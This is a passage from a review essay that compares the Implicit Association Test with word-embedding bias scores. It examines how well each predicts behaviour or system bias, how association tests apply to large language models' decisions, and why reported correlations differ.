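| Kurdi and colleagues, 2019 | towards social groups | 36,071 people | about 0.10 |

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test: III*, found that self-reports predicted behaviour better than the IAT overall. The average correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.36. For behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT predicted better, with a correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.12 for self-reports. This supported the idea that the IAT is most useful where people are reluctant to state their views.

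Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) disputed this in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*. With more studies and different rules for including results, they found that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questions did. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that the new analysis included behaviour that nobody had reason to expect the IAT to predict. They also argued that a correlation of 0.15 can matter when it affects millions of people, or the same person many times. Oswald and colleagues answered that no one had shown that such small effects add up in this way outside the laboratory.

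In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues used far more data, from 217 research reports, and found a lower correlation of 0.10 between IAT scores and behaviour. The team included Greenwald and Banaji, both proponents of the test, so the lower figure can't be attributed to its critics. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Noise in the IAT scores weakens the observed correlation, but correcting for a test–retest correlation of 0.50 raises it only to 0.14, or to 0.20 if the measure of behaviour is equally noisy. The IAT did help predict behaviour alongside self-reports. In a model with both, the standardised coefficients were 0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for self-reports.

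Results vary widely around the average. The mean correlation was 0.37 in studies where the test and the behaviour matched closely, the behaviour involved a choice between two groups, and the study met three other methodological conditions. It was 0.02 in studies that did poorly on all these points. These means come from only 13 and 6 results, and the researchers identified the conditions from the same data, so new studies would probably show a smaller gap.

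A correlation between IAT scores and behaviour doesn't show that the measured association causes the behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed scores on the IAT and similar tests, usually by a small amount, but those changes did not produce corresponding changes in behaviour. This result is evidence against a simple causal link, but weaker evidence against any link at all, because most of the changes were small and brief.

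In *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct*, Schimmack (2021) reanalysed studies that had measured the same attitudes with several direct and indirect tests. If the IAT measures a separate, implicit attitude, it should agree with other indirect tests in ways that self-reports do not. He found little or no evidence of this, and concluded that the IAT is a noisy measure of the same attitudes that people report. He estimated that about 20 per cent of the variance in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences.

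Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied that several theories of automatic thinking allow both kinds of test to reflect one underlying attitude, and that experiments count as evidence alongside correlations. Allowing for a single attitude is a smaller concession than it may seem, because a test can record automatic responses without measuring a separate attitude. Vianello and Bar-Anan defended the view, supported by an earlier study of theirs, that there are two related but distinct attitudes. But none of the replies shows that a person's score predicts that person's behaviour well.

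### Embedding scores and the systems built on them

For embeddings, researchers usually test whether the bias score predicts the behaviour of software that uses the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on coreference resolution and hate-speech detection. In coreference resolution, a program decides which person a pronoun refers to, for example whether "she" means the nurse or the farmer. In hate-speech detection, it labels abusive posts.

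Their experiments followed the same steps each time:

1. Train an embedding and measure its bias with the WEAT.
2. Strengthen or weaken the bias, either by removing selected sentences from the text before training or by moving the finished vectors.
3. Build the system on the altered embedding, and compare its errors for different groups.
4. Repeat with other alterations, then correlate the WEAT scores with the differences in errors.

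A study of hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish found no consistent correlation across tasks between WEAT scores and bias in the models' output. The clearest relation was in coreference resolution, where it was moderate and positive with word2vec but disappeared with fastText. English hate-speech detection showed no overall relation, partly because two opposite relations cancelled out. A higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in the share of abusive posts the system caught when the researchers had adjusted the finished vectors, but with a smaller gap when they had altered the text.

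Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using the WEAT to judge whether a system is fair, but still consider it a good tool for describing human texts. Their experiments support the advice well. They don't test how well the WEAT describes texts, because a system's errors also depend on its other training data, and a score can describe a text accurately without predicting those errors.

Later work suggests that part of the mismatch came from the choice of words for WEAT. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with target and attribute words taken from the tests used to evaluate the systems. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference resolution but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, a WEAT score of zero still corresponded to an accuracy gap of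 about 0.1 between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences, so it did not mean that the system was fair.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence in language models. Earlier researchers had reported that a measure of bias inside a model correlated strongly with bias in its output, but they had taken both measurements on the same data set. With a different data set for the internal measure, r² fell to 0.025. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) did find a strong correlation between a variant of the WEAT and bias in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. That comparison covered only five language models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

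In both IAT and embedding studies, prediction improves when the test and the behaviour involve the same groups, words and situations. But a closer match also makes the result less informative about other situations, and researchers usually want a bias test because they cannot test every use in advance.

### Associations and decisions in language models

Companies often don't release the internal vectors of their language models, so researchers have begun to measure associations from the models' answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the IAT for this purpose. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to assign one of them to each word on a list of wedding and office words. The score is

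(share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

If Julia gets six wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. The maximum is 1, and 0 means no association. The test uses no response times or vectors, so it is a third method rather than a version of the other two.

A second test measured bias in decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes and biased decisions for the same number. GPT-4, one of the eight models, had seemed almost free of bias on existing tests with more direct questions about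 stereotypes.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint, compares word associations and embeddings as predictors of GPT-4's decisions. Across 617 cases, the word-association score had a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.097, and an embedding score had 0.015. Both are low, but a one-point rise in the word-association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7.

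The comparison put embeddings at a disadvantage in two ways. The vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model, so they could reveal GPT-4's associations only where the two models shared them. GPT-4 also completed the association task and the decision in the same prompt, so it may have chosen Julia for the wedding workshop partly because it had just paired her with "wedding". The result still shows that a model's most recent output predicts its next answer better than another model's vectors do.

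As with the IAT, averaging raised the correlation. Word-association and embedding scores correlated at 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for category averages. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time instead of asking it to choose between two. This fits the 2019 meta-analysis, which found that the IAT predicts decisions better when they involve a choice between groups.

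*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found almost no link between the social status that newer models associated with surnames and how they scored applicants with those surnames. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames. Some of the surnames suggest an upper-class family, some are common, and some are merely rare. In the association task, each model divided 100 points between levels of social status for each surname. In the decision task, it scored applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid.

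The models often associated upper-class surnames strongly with high status. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave these surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. However, the surnames hardly changed the models' decisions. For five models, the effect of an upper-class surname was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage.

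Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated with the effect on decisions at 0.20 (p = 0.63). The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, so this correlation is very weak evidence on its own, and Abdullah X calls it imprecise. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. The decisions also barely varied with the surname, which left little for the associations to predict. Results from individual models are stronger evidence, and they show that a model can have a marked association that does not affect its decision.

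This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4. The surname study gave the models relevant qualifications and mostly explicit scoring rules, whereas the workshop task forced a choice between two people with little other information. The models, stereotypes and country also differed. An association seems most likely to affect a decision when there is no better evidence, but testing this directly would require varying the amount of evidence within one study.

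### Where each method is weaker

The table compares the IAT with static word embeddings on six practical points.

| Point of comparison | Weaker method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | Embedding | An IAT score is noisy, but an embedding pools many writers and normally gives no score for one person. |
| Rare words | Embedding | A few documents can determine a rare word's vector. An IAT can use a rare word if participants recognise it. |
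| Past populations | IAT | Nobody can test people who have died. Old texts survive, though small collections give unsteady scores. |
| Image-based concepts | Embedding | An IAT can show photographs. A word embedding needs a verbal label, which may fit poorly. |
| Cost | IAT | Each new topic needs participants. Researchers can reuse a finished embedding for any words it contains. |
| Control over who is sampled | Embedding | Researchers can recruit a chosen sample for an IAT, though website data come from volunteers. The writers behind a web crawl are mostly unknown. |

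## Why the correlations differ

Embedding scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of 50 occupations, at about 0.36 with average scores on 95 IATs, and at −0.14 with the effect sizes of the eight IATs in the 2017 study. Eight tests are too few to tell whether the last two figures really differ. The gap between 0.90 and 0.36 is real, and the best-supported explanation is that women's share varies far more across occupations than the strength of people's preferences varies across IAT topics.

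### Number of cases

The usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation r comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity z whose margin of error depends only on the number of cases, n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

The interval comes from adding and subtracting the margin, then converting the results back to correlations. The intervals below are new calculations from the studies' published figures and do not appear in the studies themselves.

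| Comparison | Cases | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations and share of women | 50 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WEAT and average D scores | 93 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.53 |
| WEAT and IAT effect sizes, 2017 | 8 | −0.14 | −0.77 to 0.63 |

The near-zero correlation for the eight tests is compatible with a true correlation of 0.36, because its interval contains the whole interval for the larger collection (p = 0.26 for the difference). With eight cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.36 would need about 30 cases to reach significance.

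The first two intervals do not overlap, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.36 is probably not due to chance. But the intervals are calculated as if the cases were a random sample, and they leave out the effect of the researchers' choices of words, text and formula. Garg and colleagues' correlation of 0.71 for a different list of occupations falls outside the first interval, and the 2017 measure reached a rank correlation of only 0.505 on Bommasani and Liang's 104 professions.

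The correlation of 0.36 is also at the low end for IATs. With the same word vectors, the model trained on valence ratings reached 0.51 overall and 0.74 for IATs that used words instead of pictures. The highest correlations for IATs are therefore about as high as some of those for occupations.

### Range and direction

A correlation depends on how much the cases differ from one another. The 50 occupations run from almost no women to almost all, so even a rough measure can put most of them in approximately the right order. If a study keeps only part of that range, the correlation falls although the measure is no worse. For a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout, the new correlation is

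r′ = r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

where k is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. Suppose the occupations were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent women, and a researcher kept only those with a majority of women. The standard deviation would halve, and a correlation of 0.90 would become about 0.72. With a third of the original standard deviation it would be 0.57.

The effect sizes of the eight IATs of 2017 vary much less than those of Lynott and colleagues' 16 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.33 against 1.07. By the formula above, the 16 tests' correlation of 0.78 with word counts would have been only about 0.36 if they had varied as little as the eight did. (It is a coincidence that this equals the correlation for the 95 IATs.)

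All eight tests also have positive effect sizes, because Caliskan and colleagues listed each pair so that the expected result was positive. The correlation therefore measures agreement about size but not about direction. In a calculation that is not in the paper, adding a second copy of each test with the target groups swapped, so that "flowers, insects" also appears as "insects, flowers" with both effect sizes negative, raises the correlation from −0.14 to 0.95.

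When every test is entered in both directions, the positive results form one cluster and the negative results another, and the gap between the clusters determines the correlation. The correlation would still be 0.92 if the largest WEAT effects belonged to the tests with the smallest IAT effects, so the 0.95 is not evidence that the two measures agree about the size of effects. The same set of results can give a correlation near zero or near one, depending on whether direction counts.

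The direction of the associations contributes to the correlation for the occupations, because some lean male and others female. It also contributes somewhat for the 95 IATs, because either topic in a pair can be favored.

Those 95 IATs have a restricted range of their own. Bhatia and Walasek found a correlation of 0.53 between the predicted pleasantness of the two topics in a pair. For example, "friends" and "family" both have high predictions, while "capital punishment" and "imprisonment" both have low ones. An IAT score depends on the difference between the topics, which is small when they are similar. If both topics vary equally, this correlation makes the standard deviation of the predicted differences about 31 per cent smaller than it would be for unrelated topics, but the errors in the two predictions do not necessarily shrink as well.

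A narrow range lowers correlations as a matter of mathematics, and the eight tests clearly have a narrow range. This effect's share of the gap between 0.90 and 0.36 is unknown, because percentages of women and D scores have no common unit for comparing their ranges.

### The ceiling on the WEAT effect size

The eight tests have a further problem, which is that the WEAT effect size is a poor measure of amount. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, analysed it mathematically. They rewrote d in terms of standardised association scores, meaning each word's distance from the average of all the target words, in standard deviations:

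d = 2 × (mean standardised score of the first group)

When the groups are equally large, this mean cannot exceed 1, so d cannot exceed 2. The effect size reaches that limit when all the words in one group have the same score and all the words in the other group share a different score, however close the two scores are.

As a result, d can rise because the scores within each group become more alike, even if the groups move closer together. The example below uses invented association scores.

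| Case | First group | Second group | Difference in means | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate, wide spread | 0.20, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.20, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.115 | 1.15 |
| Overlapping, narrow spread | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, −0.01 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0.01 | 0.070 | 1.61 |

The second case has the larger d, even though in the first case the group means are further apart and every word in the first group scores higher than every word in the second group.

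Schröder and colleagues used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to compare stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT. They tested a shorter and a longer list of titles. The shorter list separated the two groups more clearly but had the lower effect size. They conclude that the WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but can't measure how large it is. Correlating effect sizes requires measuring how large each bias is.

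Schröder and colleagues also prove that d can be zero when individual words have clear associations. If the two words in each group score 0.10 and 0.02, the group means are equal and d is zero, although all four words lean towards the same attribute. They count this as a failure because they call a set of words biased if even one word in it is. This zero matters less for comparisons with the IAT, which also measures only the difference between two categories.

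The ceiling does not explain the result of −0.14, however. It squeezes high values together without changing their order, so it cannot affect a rank correlation, and the rank correlation across the eight tests is −0.02. It is also possible to undo the squeezing by converting each d to the usual Cohen's d, which has no upper limit:

Cohen's d = d ÷ √(1 − d² ÷ 4)

This conversion moves the correlation with the IAT further from agreement, to −0.36, mainly because the career test ends up even further from the other tests. Both correlations are new calculations from the published effect sizes.

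A ceiling on the scores also cannot fully explain why the correlation is higher for occupations than for IATs. The WEFAT, which produced the 0.90 correlation for occupations, also divides each word's score by a standard deviation, which limits it to the same range. The 0.36 correlation for IATs came from scores that Bhatia and Walasek deliberately did not divide by a standard deviation.

Even undivided scores may not be fully comparable between tests that use different attribute words. Schröder and colleagues show that a word's highest possible association score equals the distance between the average vectors of the two attribute sets, after scaling every attribute vector to length 1. The maximum may therefore differ between a test with "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words and one with male and female words. This does not affect the 95 IATs, which all used the same attribute words in the WEAT,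 but the eight tests of 2017 used several different sets, so leaving out the division would not have made their scores fully comparable.

### Measurement error

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The standard formula for this, known as attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.44.

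The formula also sets a minimum for the product of the two reliabilities. Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, an observed correlation of 0.90 implies a product of at least 0.81, apart from sampling error. Both the gender scores of those 50 occupation words and the employment figures must therefore contain little random error.

Noise in individual scores hardly affects the average for each of the 95 IATs, because each average comes from roughly 2,100 responses. With a standard deviation of 0.36 between people, as in the gender–career data, the typical error of the average is only 0.008.

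Random error would therefore have to come almost entirely from the embedding. A true correlation of 0.90 would appear as 0.36 only if the reliability of the embedding scores were about 0.16. Du and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 for most words when they retrained embeddings, although they measured gender scores and tested only one source of error. Random error probably contributes to the gap but is unlikely to be the main cause.

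Sampling error is a much better explanation for the eight tests. Three of the IAT effects come from samples of 26 or 32 people, and five of the WEAT effects come from groups of six or eight target words. A different choice of names or school subjects would have given a different effect size (d).

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue that the WEAT hides this uncertainty. It averages the cosines for each word, then treats those averages as the raw data. Averages vary less than single cosines, so dividing by their standard deviation gives a larger effect size. In their simulations, single cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08. With eight attribute words on each side, the standard deviation of a word's association score would be 0.04 if the cosines varied independently, so dividing the same gap by it would give an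 effect size twice as large.

To illustrate the problem, they drew 256 random cosines for 16 target words and 16 attribute words from a distribution with no association, and picked out one unusual draw. Its d was 1.27, higher than three of the eight real effects in the 2017 study. The example shows how imprecise d is with short lists. When there is no association, the standard deviation of d with eight target words a side is about 0.5. The example does not show that the 2017 associations are accidents, because such a result has a chance of roughly one in a hundred and the WEAT's permutation test would flag it as unusual.

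The error in d is smaller when d is close to its ceiling. If the target words are a random sample of suitable words, the usual large-sample formula gives a typical error of about 0.3 for four of the five tests with short lists, and about 0.1 or less for the fifth, the career test, and the three tests with longer lists. These are rough figures calculated from the published results. The eight WEAT effects have a standard deviation of only 0.23, so most of the differences between them could come from which words happened to be on the lists. If so, the effects could not correlate strongly with anything.

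Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead propose modelling each cosine separately, with estimates for each target word and for the group as a whole, and including neutral words for comparison. They applied this method to published lists of words about religion, gender and race. The uncertainty ranges were wide and the differences between types of word were mostly small, so they recommend longer lists. They did not compare their estimates with IAT results, so it is unknown whether the method would improve agreement.

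### Gender and liking in text

Embeddings may also capture some kinds of association better than others. English marks gender with particular words. Someone who writes about a nurse will often refer to that person as "she" or "he" in the next sentence, and the WEFAT includes these pronouns among its attribute words. But writers express a liking for dogs over cats through thousands of different words, or through what they choose to describe, and few of these words appear on a list of 25 pleasant terms.

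This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that very long lists of rated words predict IAT scores better than short ones. But neither of the main studies tested it. Testing it would require measuring many kinds of belief about the same things with the same embeddings.

Joseph and Morgan came close to this when they compared embeddings with surveys. They asked 247 American online workers about 57 kinds of person, such as "doctor", "thug" and "sister". The questions covered 17 dimensions: how good, powerful and active such people are, their age and gender, their likely membership of five ethnic groups, and their association with seven institutions such as medicine and the family. They scored 56 of these words with 12 embeddings, using several word lists and formulas, and correlated the scores with the average survey answers. They also used three older sets of survey data.

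The average correlation was 0.32, which is lower than the paper's description of a close match would suggest. This average includes many poor combinations of embedding, word list and formula. The correlation depended more on the dimension being measured than on any of these choices. Associations with institutions had the highest correlations on average. Gender also correlated well, while age and race did not, and correlations were higher for goodness and power than for activity.

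Embeddings did best on the dimensions where the average survey answers differed most from one kind of person to another. Across the dimensions, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with the variance of those answers. This is a simpler explanation of the result for gender than the idea that embeddings capture what the language marks most clearly, though the result supports that idea too. The 57 kinds of person on the list included "brother", "sister", "father" and "mother", which are at the extremes of gender, but none were as extreme for race. Respondents thought that 47.3 per cent of criminals were Black, the highest figure for any kind of person on the list.

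Joseph and Morgan accept that a different list, with strongly racialised words and few gendered ones, might reverse the positions of race and gender. The list made a large difference in one of their own checks, which tested an embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered to remove gender bias. Its gender scores correlated at 0.05 with people's beliefs for the occupations in Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, but at 0.4 for the people in the new survey, although the embedding and the type of belief were the same.

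The pattern also appeared for individual beliefs. The researchers compared each kind of person with all the others that respondents had rated clearly higher or lower on a dimension, and counted how often the embedding ranked the two in the same order. With the best method for each dimension, it did so 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was almost always right about the most extreme beliefs, but much less accurate for those near the middle.

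These results support range as a cause more strongly than content. Content may still matter, because variance does not fully explain the differences. People also relied more on the dimensions with more variance when deciding which label fits a person, and writers may mention such qualities more often. A researcher could separate the two causes by choosing words whose gender and pleasantness ratings vary equally, then testing which ratings the embedding predicts better.

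### Words with several senses

The category labels and pictures in an IAT usually make clear which sense of a word is meant, but a static embedding has one vector for all of a word's senses. Bhatia and Walasek suspected that this caused their model's error about Coke, but they did not test it. Most of the occupation words on the 2017 list have one main sense, which may have contributed to the 0.90 correlation.

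Joseph and Morgan checked whether embeddings were less accurate for words with more senses in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The number of senses did not consistently predict accuracy in their four sets of survey data. This counts against ambiguity as a major cause, but the check was weak because, for their own survey, they had already removed words that are mainly verbs, such as "suspect", and kept only words that usually refer to a kind of person.

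The number of senses is also a poor guide to how much ambiguity distorts a score. A word can have many senses that writers rarely use, or only two that are equally common and very different in tone. For an IAT topic such as "coke", a more useful measure would be how often the word refers to the drink in the text used to train the embedding.
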